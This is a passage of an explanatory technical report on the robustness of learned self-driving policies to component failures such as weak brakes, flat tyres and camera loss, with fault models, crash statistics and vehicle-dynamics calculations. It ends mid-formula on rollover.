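# Robustness of Learned Driving Policies to Component Failures

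## What does a component failure change for a learned driving policy?

A learned driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. Older self-driving systems divide that job among separate programs that detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path and control the car. A learned policy does most or all of it in one trained model. Engineers usually train that model on a real or simulated vehicle in working order, but tyres can lose pressure, brakes can lose force and cameras can go dark. Each of these is a component failure, or fault, which means a partial or total loss of function in a part of the vehicle or its sensors that was not caused by an attacker.

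A learned driving policy works in a loop. Cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and motion sensors provide an observation, which the policy maps to an output. If the output is a path, a low-level controller converts it into pedal and steering commands. The vehicle moves, the sensors measure the result, and the loop repeats. *Beyond Planning* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) describes a system for the driving simulator CARLA that issues new commands 20 times a second.

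*SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives a typical definition of a policy that outputs a path. The policy takes raw sensor data $o_t$ and outputs a list of future positions, called waypoints, $\tau = \{(x_t, y_t)\}_{t=1}^{T}$, spaced at a fixed time interval. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) describes how a controller in CARLA follows these waypoints. It computes a desired speed from their average spacing and steers towards a point about 4 metres ahead. It brakes when the desired speed falls below 0.4 m/s or when the car is going more than 10% above the desired speed. A PID formula sets the size of each correction by adding the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a fixed number that does not depend on how well the brakes work.

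A policy can also output pedal and steering commands directly instead of a path. That leaves fewer parts to engineer, but according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, most research has moved to paths because they are easier to judge. Engineers can check a path for collisions before the car follows it and compare it with a recorded drive, while the effect of a command depends on the vehicle's state. This dependence also matters when a component fails. "Be 12 metres further on in one second" means the same thing on any car, and a controller can measure how far the car falls short, whereas the effect of "press the brake to 40%" depends on the brakes.

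*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) sorts the training methods into two broad categories. In imitation learning, training reduces the difference between the network's output and an expert driver's recorded actions in the same situation. The survey cautions that a recorded path is one driver's choice on one occasion, not a universal optimum. The driver also made that choice in a working car, so the braking distances in the data suit working brakes. Wang and colleagues somewhat reduce this dependence on the car's condition by training their controller to match the expert's positions, headings and speeds instead of pedal commands.

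In reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, trained such a policy in the MetaDrive simulator. It earned reward for progress along the route, a small bonus for speed, and 10 points for arriving. It lost 10 points for leaving the road and 20 for a collision. This kind of policy learns how late it can brake by experimenting on one car, without being shown how, so its braking habit is specific to that car.

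### Where a fault enters the loop

Researchers commonly model driving as a partially observable Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state $s$, which includes the car's speed and position and everything around it. The policy receives only an observation $o$ of this state, drawn from an observation function $O(o \mid s)$, and takes an action $a$. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$ scores the step.

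To describe a damaged car, add fault parameters $\theta$: numbers for the vehicle's present condition, such as its mass, its remaining braking force and which cameras work. They appear in two places:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, \theta), \qquad o_t \sim O(o_t \mid s_t, \theta).$$

A flat tyre, weak brakes or a heavy load changes $T$. The policy receives the same information as before, but its commands move the car differently. (A heavy load is no fault, since nothing has broken, but it enters at the same place.) Wang and colleagues give a concrete version for forward acceleration:

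$$a_x = \frac{k_d\, a_d + k_b\, a_b}{k_m} + d_x - g \sin\gamma.$$

Here $a_d$ and $a_b$ are the accelerations that the engine and the brakes produce on a healthy car, $\gamma$ is the slope of the road and $d_x$ is any other disturbance. The three factors $k$ equal 1 on a healthy car. Weak brakes lower $k_b$, and extra mass raises $k_m$.

A dead camera changes the observation function $O$ but not the transition function $T$. The car still responds to the pedals in the same way, but the policy has less information to act on. If camera $i$ normally delivers an image $h_i(s)$, one can write its output as $m_i h_i(s)$, with $m_i = 0$ when the camera is dead. A frozen camera is slightly harder to model because it keeps delivering an image of an earlier state, so $s$ must include the stored image.

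The theory literature has separate models for changes to the dynamics and changes to the observations. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) writes the dynamics as $T(s' \mid s, a, \theta)$ and notes that the problem is partially observable, with $\theta$ as the hidden state. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) mentions a related model in which the hidden context affects only the observations, but that model has no actions. A model of component failures in a car has to cover both kinds of change.

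Li and colleagues split the transition into one part for the car and one for its surroundings, and assume that other traffic reacts to the car's position but not directly to its pedals. Under this assumption, a mechanical fault changes only the car's part, so what the policy has learned about other road users stays valid.

The boundary between the two entry points depends on what counts as the action. If the policy outputs a path, the low-level controller is part of $T$, and its feedback can compensate for some of a mechanical fault before it affects the policy. A speed sensor fault can enter at both points because the policy and the controller may both use the sensor's readings.

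### A car with a weak brake

Wang and colleagues measured a deceleration of 4.83 m/s² at full brake on their simulated car. Suppose its brakes have lost 40% of their force, so that $k_b = 0.6$, and it is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary queue 30 metres ahead. The arithmetic below ignores delays in the brakes.

Stopping in 30 metres requires a constant deceleration of 3.75 m/s². A policy trained on the healthy car would have learned to achieve this with a brake command of about 78%. On the damaged car, the same command produces a deceleration of 2.25 m/s², so the car reaches the queue at 34 km/h.

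A real policy would adjust its command during the stop. Ten metres in, the healthy car would have slowed to 12.2 m/s, but the damaged one only to 13.4 m/s. The next observations would reflect the difference, and a reasonable policy would brake harder. This feedback hides small faults quite well, but it can't prevent a collision here, because full braking now gives only 2.9 m/s² and the car needs 38.8 metres to stop. Even with full braking from the start, it hits the queue at about 26 km/h. Some controllers already brake as hard as they can before any fault occurs. The one that Wang and colleagues call the most widely used on their benchmark switches between full throttle and full brake, so it can apply a weakened brake for longer but not harder.

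A plan to drive at 47 km/h instead of 54 would have worked, because 47 km/h is about the highest speed from which the damaged car can stop in 30 metres. A policy that outputs a path has the same problem, because its waypoints describe a stop that only the healthy car can perform.

Li and colleagues ran into the same limit in simulation. One of their methods takes the state that the original car would have reached and solves for the command that brings the altered car to it:

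$$a'_t = f_{\theta'}^{-1}\big(s_{t-1}, f_\theta(s_{t-1}, a_t)\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ predicts the motion of the original car and $f_{\theta'}$ that of the altered one. This works as long as the altered car can reach that state. Their counterexample is a car whose front wheels no longer turn as far as they did in training. They conclude that adjusting the commands alone cannot cope with drastic changes.

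The policy may also have no direct evidence that the brakes are at fault. At the 78% command the car decelerates 1.5 m/s² less than it should, and a downhill slope of about 15% would produce the same shortfall. Wang and colleagues, who estimate disturbances from speed and rate of turn, say that their method cannot identify a loss of braking force separately.

### What to maximise

Let $J(\pi, \theta)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on a car in condition $\theta$, with later rewards discounted, and let $\theta_0$ be the healthy car. Ordinary training looks for

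$$\max_\pi J(\pi, \theta_0).$$

Training for faults on average looks for

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)}\big[J(\pi, \theta)\big],$$

where $p(\theta)$ is a distribution over vehicle conditions. *Generalized Hidden Parameter MDPs* (2020) uses the same device of drawing hidden parameters from a distribution. Training for the worst case looks for

$$\max_\pi \min_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\pi, \theta),$$

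where $\Theta$ is the set of conditions that the policy has to survive.

These can disagree about the car in the example. Li and colleagues' reward gives 10 points for arriving and deducts 20 for a collision; the rest of it is ignored here. A policy that approaches at 54 km/h scores 10 on the healthy car and −20 on the damaged one. If approaching at 47 km/h loses one point for the extra time, the slower policy scores 9 on both. When a fraction $q$ of trips have the weak brake, the fast policy averages $10 - 30q$, which is higher than 9 whenever $q$ is below one in thirty. Brakes this bad are presumably much rarer than that, so an average over realistic fault rates favours the policy that crashes, unless the penalty for a crash is far larger.

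This is a reason to make faults more common in training than on the road. Wang and colleagues give the healthy car half of the weight in $p(\theta)$ and spread the other half over random deviations. This split is a design choice, not an estimate of how often parts break. They also vary braking force only mildly, from about 78% to 128% of normal, and the training target is still the healthy expert's motion. That target makes sense while the car can still follow it, but at 60% of normal braking force it would sometimes require a stop that the car cannot make.

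Under the worst-case objective, the slower policy is better for every value of $q$, but this result depends on which cars $\Theta$ includes. If $\Theta$ includes a car with no brakes, the best policy may be to stay parked.

A policy that could tell the two cars apart would score 10 on the healthy car and 9 on the damaged car, which beats both fixed policies on average and ties with the slower policy in the worst case. The fault itself accounts for one of the 30 points lost, and no policy can recover it in this example. The other 29 are lost by driving the damaged car as if it were healthy.

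### Onset and warning

The *Hidden Parameter* model keeps $\theta$ fixed for the whole task, which fits a car that is already damaged when it starts driving. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) models a hidden context that changes over time according to its own transition rule. Writing that rule for fault parameters as $p(\theta_{t+1} \mid \theta_t)$ also covers cases where $\theta$ changes during the task.

| Onset | Example | Behaviour of $\theta$ |
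|---|---|---|
| Present at start | One camera is dead when the trip begins | Constant |
| Gradual | A tyre leaks slowly | Drifts a little at each step |
| Sudden | A tyre bursts | Jumps once, at an unpredictable time |
| Intermittent | A camera has a loose connector | Switches back and forth |

What a test result shows depends on when the failure occurs. Wang and colleagues scaled the simulated car's mass and brake torque before each drive began. A good score there is evidence that the policy can handle a car that starts out damaged. It doesn't show how the policy handles the seconds after a sudden failure, when the car is already committed to a manoeuvre that suited its earlier condition.

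Whether the vehicle reports the fault also matters. A tyre-pressure warning or a lost video signal directly reveals part of $\theta$, which engineers can give the policy as an extra input. Li and colleagues do something similar by giving their network the ratio of the altered parameters to the original ones. Without a report, the policy can only infer the fault from how the car moves or from inconsistent sensor data.

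### Weather and attacks

Ice and weak brakes can both lengthen a stop, and they enter the equations in much the same way. Wang and colleagues' list of parameters includes tyre-road friction alongside brake force. Safety law distinguishes them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses "functional safety" for hazards from malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards such as fog, rain or glare in a system with no fault. It also defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of a component's intended behaviour. In practice, unlike weather, which affects every car on the road and passes, a fault affects one car and lasts until someone repairs it.

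Attacks also differ from component failures because an attacker can study the policy and choose the disturbance that does the most damage, so the minimum in the worst-case objective is a fair description of the threat. Wear and breakage aren't chosen to exploit the policy's weaknesses, so an average over them is at least meaningful, provided that someone has chosen $p(\theta)$ with care.

### When normal driving has to end

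The operational design domain is the set of road, speed, weather and vehicle conditions in which an automated system is designed to drive. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the definition in SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation. The definition's examples concern environment, geography, time of day, traffic and roads, but not the car's own condition. The list is open-ended, so a developer can add a limit such as a minimum braking force.

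Fallback is the response when normal driving cannot continue. Under J3016, either a system failure that affects driving performance or an exit from the operational design domain triggers it. An automated system's fallback aims to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown among the reasons for ending a trip this way. Newer United Nations texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, the car should stop fully with the parking brake on, and it could stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a nearby parking spot.

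Connected Automated Driving's taxonomy entry *Dynamic driving task fallback* treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and a system that can perform one may be unable to perform the other. In the notation above, fallback changes the reward so that the policy earns it for stopping somewhere sensible instead of for arriving. A policy rewarded only for arriving has not been trained for fallback.

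A stopped car is not necessarily safe either. Brettin and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition can still carry more risk than society accepts. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They judged that response unsafe under their assumptions. For the car with the weak brake, stopping also depends on the damaged part. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) describes the two simplest manoeuvres as a straight stop and a stop within the lane. From 54 km/h, either would take this car at least 38.8 metres instead of 23.3.

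Faults also differ in how much ability the car must retain. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes faults after which the system should continue in a degraded mode from those after which it need only reach a minimal risk condition. For automated parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a vehicle that sustains recognised damage to go directly to a minimal risk condition. This rule covers only damage that the system recognises, and the system may not recognise that a brake has lost 40% of its force.

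## Which component failures matter most?

The expected harm from a fault $f$ is its frequency multiplied by the average harm each time it occurs:

$$H_f = \lambda_f\, h_f.$$

Here $\lambda_f$ is the number of times the fault appears per million kilometres, and $h_f$ is the average harm per occurrence, for example in injuries. The harm $h_f$ depends largely on how soon the vehicle can detect the fault and how much control remains. A burst tyre is obvious within a second, while a weak brake can go unnoticed for weeks, until the first hard stop. Control here means how hard the car can still brake and turn, and how much of its surroundings it can still perceive.

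Crash statistics mostly measure the product $H_f$, and they measure it for human drivers. They rarely distinguish a common fault that seldom causes harm from a rare fault that usually does.

### Crashes with human drivers

The main US evidence on why cars crash is almost twenty years old. Investigators for the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey went to crash scenes between 2005 and 2007 and recorded the events that led up to each crash. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a fact sheet from the US road safety regulator, scales their 5,470 crashes up to about 2.19 million nationwide. The investigators normally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes and to the vehicle in 2%.

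Of the estimated 44,000 crashes with a vehicle-related critical reason, tyres and wheels account for 35% and brakes for 22%. Steering, suspension, transmission and engine together account for 3%, and the remaining 40% are other or unknown problems. The ranking of tyres above brakes is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap, at about 24% to 46% for tyres and 7% to 37% for brakes. The investigators also inspected the cars only from the outside, so they were more likely to notice a shredded tyre than a fault inside the brake system.

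Tyre problems look much more common in the same survey when one counts every crash in which they were present. *Tire-Related Factors in the Pre-Crash Phase* (Choi, 2012) included tyre problems that investigators had recorded only as an "associated factor", a condition that might have played a role. On that count, 9% of crashes involved a vehicle with a tyre problem, while tyres were the critical reason in about 0.7%.

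The gap comes from the coding rules, which let the investigator name only one critical reason for a crash. Suppose a driver with bald tyres follows too closely on a wet road and slides into the car ahead. The investigator will probably choose the following distance as the critical reason and record the tyres as an associated factor. Counting critical reasons therefore misses many faults that combined with a driver's mistake, while counting associated factors includes some faults that had nothing to do with the crash.

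The gap is also wide for heavy trucks. FMCSA's *Report to Congress on the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2006), from the US agency that regulates trucking, covers 967 crashes from 2001 to 2003 that killed or injured someone. A state inspector examined each truck after the crash. The vehicle was the critical reason for 10% of the trucks that were assigned a critical reason, or about 6% of all trucks in the crashes. By comparison, 29.4% of all trucks had a brake problem, which could be anything from failed brakes to brakes out of adjustment. The coders recorded these problems without judging whether they had contributed to the crash.

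In the study's crashes between a truck and a passenger vehicle, 27% of the trucks had a recorded brake problem, compared with 2% of the passenger vehicles. Truck brakes may well be in worse condition, but the study describes a thorough inspection only for the trucks, so closer inspection probably explains part of the difference.

Neither kind of count measures how much a fault affects the risk of crashing, which also depends on how common the fault is among vehicles that did not crash. IIHS (2008), the US insurers' road safety institute, listed the lack of such a comparison group among the truck study's flaws. If 29% of all trucks on the road had similar brake problems, the figure for crashed trucks would not be evidence that brake problems raise the risk of crashing.

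IIHS (2016) describes a study that compared each truck in an injury or fatal crash in North Carolina with another truck of the same type at the same place, weekday and time of day. Brake violations serious enough to take a truck out of service tripled the risk of crashing. Any vehicle defect of that severity made the risk 4.6 times as high (a 362% increase).

The two truck studies can be combined into a rough estimate. If a share $p$ of crashed trucks has a defect that multiplies risk by $R$, and the defect really causes the extra risk, then the share of crashes due to it is

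$$p\,\frac{R-1}{R}.$$

With $p = 0.294$ and $R = 3$, this comes to about 20%. That is probably too high, since $p$ includes mild problems and the tripling applies to severe ones. Companies that neglect brakes may also employ more tired drivers, which would inflate $R$. Still, brakes could matter considerably more than the critical reasons suggest.

### How often tyres fail, and how many people die

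Low tyre pressure is common. Choi's counts imply that about 11% of the tyres measured on crashed cars were more than 25% below the recommended pressure, and about the same share were exactly at it. Some of the low tyres may have lost air in the crash. About 90% of the badly underinflated tyres were on cars with no recorded tyre problem before the crash, so the typical underinflated tyre does little immediate harm. Cars with correctly inflated tyres were less likely to have a recorded tyre problem, but this is partly circular because underinflation itself counts as a tyre problem.

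When tyre faults contribute to a crash, the crash can be severe. In Choi's data, 45% of sport utility vehicles with tyre problems rolled over, compared with less than 25% for every other body type.

According to NHTSA's current tyre advice to drivers, 511 people died in tyre-related crashes in the United States in 2024. IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* puts all US road deaths that year at 39,254, so tyre-related crashes account for about 1.3% of them. NHTSA's earlier estimates were lower. Choi cites 414 deaths a year from flat tyres and blowouts before cars had pressure monitors, and Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Campaign Highlights Tire Care* (2014) gives nearly 200.

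These figures don't show that tyres became more dangerous after 2014, because the 2014 estimate may be too low. ISHN's *Federal regulators deflated the numbers on tire-related crash deaths* reports that a critic named Whitfield compared the regulator's small crash sample with its much fuller database of fatal crashes and found that the sample had missed roughly two-thirds of the deaths. If that correction applies to the 2014 estimate, the true number was around 600, and deaths had fallen modestly by 2024.

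### Failures in automated vehicles

California used to require companies testing automated cars to report each disengagement, meaning each time the car left automated mode because of a technical failure or because the test driver had to take over. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024), in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports by cause for the US Department of Transportation. Among reports with a known cause, they attributed 618 of 8,151 (about 8%) to a "hardware issue" in 2022 and 671 of 6,466 (about 10%) in 2023.

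More specific causes are harder to find in the reports. For 2022, Khan and colleagues counted 35 sensor issues, 22 delays in sensor input, 67 braking issues and 5 steering issues. Braking issues rose to 263 in 2023. Khan and colleagues warn that their labels generally describe what the system did badly, not the root cause, so a braking issue could be a worn part or a planner that braked too late.

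A few companies also dominate the totals. Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports. In 2023, Motional filed 593 reports, 95% of them under "system", the category that contains hardware and software issues. Those reports made up over a third of the category. Across the two years, human drivers started 86% of the disengagements, sometimes as a precaution. Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description, and the rest repeated stock phrases.

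Older reports attribute very different shares of disengagements to faults because they define the cause differently. Khan and colleagues review two earlier analyses, one that attributed 26% of 5,731 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 to hardware and software, and another that attributed 14% of disengagements in 2021 to faults. The Robot Report lists 13 "hardware discrepancies" among 63 Waymo disengagements. In an early Google report described by Consumer Watchdog, 272 of 341 disengagements were classed as "a failure of the autonomous technology", which covered broken wires, odd sensor readings and anomalies in steering or braking. A reader could put the hardware share anywhere from 8% to 80%, and none of these figures is a failure rate per kilometre.

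California's disengagement reports covered over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025 (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026), but companies did not have to include cars operating under deployment permits. The state has since abandoned the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*). Under new rules announced in April (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026), companies must instead report malfunctions that prevent the automated system from driving reliably, as well as distance travelled. If companies describe the failed part in enough detail, researchers could finally estimate $\lambda_f$ for automated cars.

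### Cameras that degrade without a warning

The clearest recent evidence on late detection comes from a federal investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system, which perceives the road with cameras alone and requires a human driver to supervise it. Tesla added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. In March 2026, NHTSA opened a deeper analysis of that software, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

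In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or alerted the driver only just before the crash. Tesla found that a later update might have affected three of the nine. The regulator plans to examine six more incidents, and it believes gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) notes, citing Reuters, that this stage of the investigation is required before a recall.

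In July, the regulator asked about a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the news site Electrek.

The glare case is relevant because a dirty or scratched lens can also leave a camera delivering images with too little information, though glare itself is not a component failure. Software can easily detect a missing video signal, but it has to judge whether a poor image is good enough. Nine crashes among millions of cars don't establish a failure rate, but they are evidence that this judgement can come too late even with a human in the driving seat.

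### Why driverless fleets may differ

The 2% of crashes attributed to vehicles depends on how badly people drive. Suppose automation prevented 80% of the crashes that investigators assigned to drivers and left every other crash unchanged. The vehicle's share would rise from 2% to about 8%, even though components failed no more often. Failures per kilometre are therefore a better measure for a fleet operator than shares of crashes.

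The fleet's cars are probably better maintained than privately owned ones. An operator can inspect its cars on a schedule, whereas NHTSA estimates that only 19% of consumers inflate their tyres properly. The survey's cars were also older designs. Only 2% had a tyre-pressure monitor, which US rules have required on new light vehicles since September 2007.

However, a driver who notices a vibration or smells hot brakes can stop before anything happens, and crash databases never record that trip. The regulator tells motorists to treat noise and vibration as signs of a tyre problem, and explains that they will feel a front blowout mostly in the steering and a rear one mostly in the seat. Without a driver, a car depends on its sensors and passengers to detect such signs. Its motion sensors may register a vibration, but that helps only if engineers have built or trained something to recognise it.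 Passengers might report a smell, but the car may be empty.

Driverless cars also have more parts that can fail. If a car has 30 sensors and each fails independently on one day in 10,000 (both numbers are illustrative), at least one sensor fails on about one day in 334. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have about three affected cars a day. Real failures can also happen together, for example when road dirt covers several cameras at once.

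The rest of the system may not recognize some failures. Khan and colleagues review a hazard analysis of a generic robotaxi that found 42 possible vehicle-level hazards. Its list of malfunctions includes sensors that detect objects only intermittently and sensors that keep reporting the same object. The analysis doesn't include frequencies, so it can't be used to rank these hazards, but it covers hazards that are almost absent from human crash statistics.

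### A tentative ranking

Partial brake loss matters most. It is common, at least on trucks, and can go unnoticed until the car needs its full braking force. It also weakens the emergency stop meant to protect the car from other faults. Camera failure comes next for a policy that relies mainly on cameras, chiefly because the car may not detect that its images are degraded.

Steering faults and blowouts matter next most. Either can leave a car hard to control, but steering faults seem to be rare, and a blowout is easy to detect. An ordinary flat tyre is much more common, but a leak usually leaves time to respond. Pressure monitors must warn the driver when a tyre falls 25% below the recommended pressure, so smaller losses can go unreported. Some monitors infer pressure from wheel speeds, so a faulty wheel-speed sensor could disable the tyre warning too.

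Lidar loss ranks lower, assuming that cameras and radar cover the same area. If a car's policy relied mainly on lidar, lidar loss would swap places with camera loss. A change in vehicle mass ranks last for passenger cars, but a shifting load on a truck would rank higher.

The table lists component failures from most to least important. D marks an entry that is based on data or a documented requirement, and J marks a judgement. All the data on mechanical faults come from vehicles with human drivers.

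| Failure | How often | Harm when it occurs | How soon the vehicle can detect it | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial brake loss | Brake problems on 29% of crashed trucks; critical reason in about 0.5% of car crashes (D) | High: severe defects triple truck crash risk (D) | Often only at the next hard stop (J) | Steering works, but stops are longer (J) |
| Camera loss | Failure rate unknown; probably rises with the number of cameras (J) | High if the front view is lost (J) | Missing signal: at once (J). Degraded view: sometimes just before a crash (D) | Full braking and steering, but less perception (J) |
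| Steering fault | Rare: 3% of vehicle-related critical reasons, including suspension, transmission and engine (D) | Very high if steering is lost (J) | At the next steering command, if the car measures wheel angle (J) | Braking works; steering ranges from slightly weak to none (J) |
| Blowout | Much rarer than low pressure (J) | High at speed (J) | Within about a second, usually without warning (J) | Reduced; hard braking can make the car lose control (J) |
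| Flat tyre | Low pressure is common: 11% of tyres on crashed cars were over 25% low (D) | Usually low while pressure is only reduced (D); higher once the tyre is flat (J) | Warning required at 25% below recommended pressure (D) | Most at low speed (J) |
| Wheel-speed or motion-sensor error | Unknown; probably uncommon (J) | Moderate; higher if several functions share the sensor (J) | Dead sensor: at once. Slow drift: much later (J) | Brakes and steering work, but the car may misjudge its own motion (J) |
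| Lidar loss | Unknown; probably uncommon (J) | Moderate if other sensors cover the same area (J) | Missing signal: at once. Partial loss: later (J) | Full braking and steering, but less accurate distances (J) |
| Changed mass | Most trips (J); cargo shifted on 4% of crashed trucks (D) | Low for cars, higher for trucks (J) | Soon after the car first accelerates (J) | Nearly full within the rated load (J) |

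## What do a flat tyre, weak brakes and extra load do to the car's motion?

A car brakes and turns by pushing against the road through four patches of rubber, each roughly the size of a hand. Mechanical faults change either the force a given command produces or the maximum force the car can produce.

### The friction limit

Friction caps the total force that a tyre can exert along the road:

$$\sqrt{F_x^2 + F_y^2} \le \mu F_z.$$

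Here $F_x$ is the braking or driving force, $F_y$ is the sideways force that turns the car, and $F_z$ is the load pressing the tyre onto the road. The friction coefficient $\mu$ is about 0.8 on dry asphalt. Engineers draw the limit as a circle. *Extended Pacejka Tire Model for Enhanced Vehicle Stability Control* (2023) uses the term "grip margin" for the force still available.

Braking and cornering share this limit, and because the two accelerations are at right angles, they combine by Pythagoras. Suppose a car can manage 8 m/s² in any direction and takes a bend of 130 metres radius at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Cornering needs $v^2/R = 4.8$ m/s², or 60% of the limit, which leaves 6.4 m/s², or 80%, for braking. The available braking falls faster as cornering approaches the limit, so cornering at 95% leaves only 31% for braking.

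A damaged tyre has a smaller friction circle. Ranney, Heydinger and colleagues (2003), in *Investigation of Driver Reactions to Tread Separation Scenarios*, modelled a tyre that had lost its tread but kept its air. Under the same load, its maximum sideways force was about a quarter of a normal tyre's. They intended this as a worst case, with bare steel cord around the whole tyre, and did not measure the values on a tyre-testing machine.

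### Stopping distance

A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ stops in

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad a = \min\left(\frac{F_b}{m},\ \mu g\right),$$

where $F_b$ is the most force that the brakes can produce, $m$ is the car's mass and $g$ is gravity. At 25 m/s and 8 m/s², a good hard stop on a dry road, the distance is 39 metres. (The simulated car in the earlier example braked less hard.) With half the braking force it is 78 metres. At the point where the healthy car would have stopped, the damaged one is still doing 64 km/h.

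The effect of extra mass depends on whether the brakes or the tyres' grip limits the braking force. If the brakes limit it to 12,000 N, raising the mass from 1,500 to 2,000 kg reduces the deceleration to 6 m/s² and increases the stopping distance to 52 metres. If tyre grip is the limit, the distance hardly changes, because the extra weight also presses the tyres harder onto the road.

Grip usually limits how hard a healthy car or an empty truck can brake on ordinary roads, because the brakes are strong enough to lock the wheels. A fully loaded truck is often closer to the limit of its brake force, since its brakes have to stop two or three times its empty weight and lose force when they are hot or badly adjusted. A car with weak brakes is also closer to this limit, so a load that made little difference before the fault now lengthens the stop. At half braking force and 2,000 kg, the car takes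 104 metres to stop.

On ice, the same brake fault may make no difference, because brakes that can still produce 4 m/s² are strong enough when grip allows only 2 m/s². This holds only if the loss is spread evenly over the wheels. When a hydraulic circuit fails, the wheels that still brake are limited by their own grip, so the stopping distance depends heavily on which wheels they are. Braking shifts load to the front, so the front tyres provide most of the braking force. With only its front brakes, a 1,500 kg car stops from 25 m/s in about 62 metres, and with only its rear brakes in about 97 metres. These figures assume 800 kg on the front axle, 700 kg on the rear axle, a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a centre of gravity 0.54 metres above the road.

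Many cars instead pair each front brake with the diagonally opposite rear one. Losing one pair halves the braking force. It also makes the car pull to one side, because the working front brake is stronger than the working rear one.

### Cornering with a flat tyre or a badly placed load

The simplest useful model of cornering merges the two wheels on each axle into one, and engineers therefore call it the single-track or bicycle model. A tyre produces sideways force when it travels at a slight angle to the direction in which it points. For small values of this slip angle $\alpha$, the force is proportional to it, $F_y = C\alpha$, and $C$ is the cornering stiffness. On a steady bend of radius $R$, the front wheels need a steering angle of

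$$\delta = \frac{L}{R} + K\frac{v^2}{R}, \qquad K = \frac{m_f}{C_f} - \frac{m_r}{C_r}.$$

$L$ is the wheelbase, $m_f$ and $m_r$ are the masses on the front and rear axles, and $C_f$ and $C_r$ are the combined stiffnesses of the two tyres on each axle. $K$ is the understeer gradient. If $K$ is positive, the car understeers, which means that it needs more steering to take the same bend at higher speed, while a car with negative $K$ oversteers and needs less. Above a critical speed of $\sqrt{-L/K}$, an oversteering car is unstable, so a small disturbance grows until the driver corrects it or the car spins.

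The table applies these formulas to the 1,500 kg car at 25 m/s on a bend with a 250-metre radius, with stiffnesses of 100,000 N/rad at the front and 110,000 N/rad at the rear. The deflated tyre keeps 28% of its stiffness, an assumption from a study reviewed in Li, Huang and colleagues (2021), *A Three-Dimensional Integrated Non-Linear Coordinate Control Framework*.

| Condition | Understeer gradient (degrees per g) | Steering angle at the wheels | Critical speed |
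|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.9 | 0.88° | None |
| Front tyre flat | 3.4 | 1.52° | None |
| Rear tyre flat | −1.1 | 0.36° | 137 km/h |
| 500 kg spread evenly over both axles | 1.0 | 0.91° | None |
| 500 kg over the rear axle | −1.6 | 0.23° | 112 km/h |

A policy that applied the healthy car's 0.88° of steering would run wide with the front tyre flat and turn in far too sharply with the rear tyre flat. The load's position matters more than its weight. Half a tonne spread evenly barely changes the steering, but placed over the rear axle it makes the car oversteer. The table somewhat overstates the load's effect, because a tyre's cornering stiffness rises with load, though less than in proportion.

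The flat-tyre rows depend heavily on the assumed 28%. Another study in the same review puts the loss of stiffness at only 25–40%. At a 40% loss, the example car with a flat rear tyre is almost exactly neutral. In *Should a Vehicle Always Deviate to the Tire Blowout Side*, Li, Chen and colleagues assumed a 90% loss, which would make the car unstable above about 101 km/h. Simulation can't settle which figure is right. In *Development of a Tire Blowout Experimental Platform for Dynamics and Control Validation*, Kanthala, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2026) note a lack of on-road platforms for checking such models. They are building one, with remote-controlled valves on the wheel to release the air.

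### Load height and rollover

Cornering also shifts load from the inner wheels to the outer ones. A rigid vehicle starts to tip when the inner wheels carry nothing, at a sideways acceleration of

$$a_{\text{roll}} = g\,\frac{T}{2h},$$

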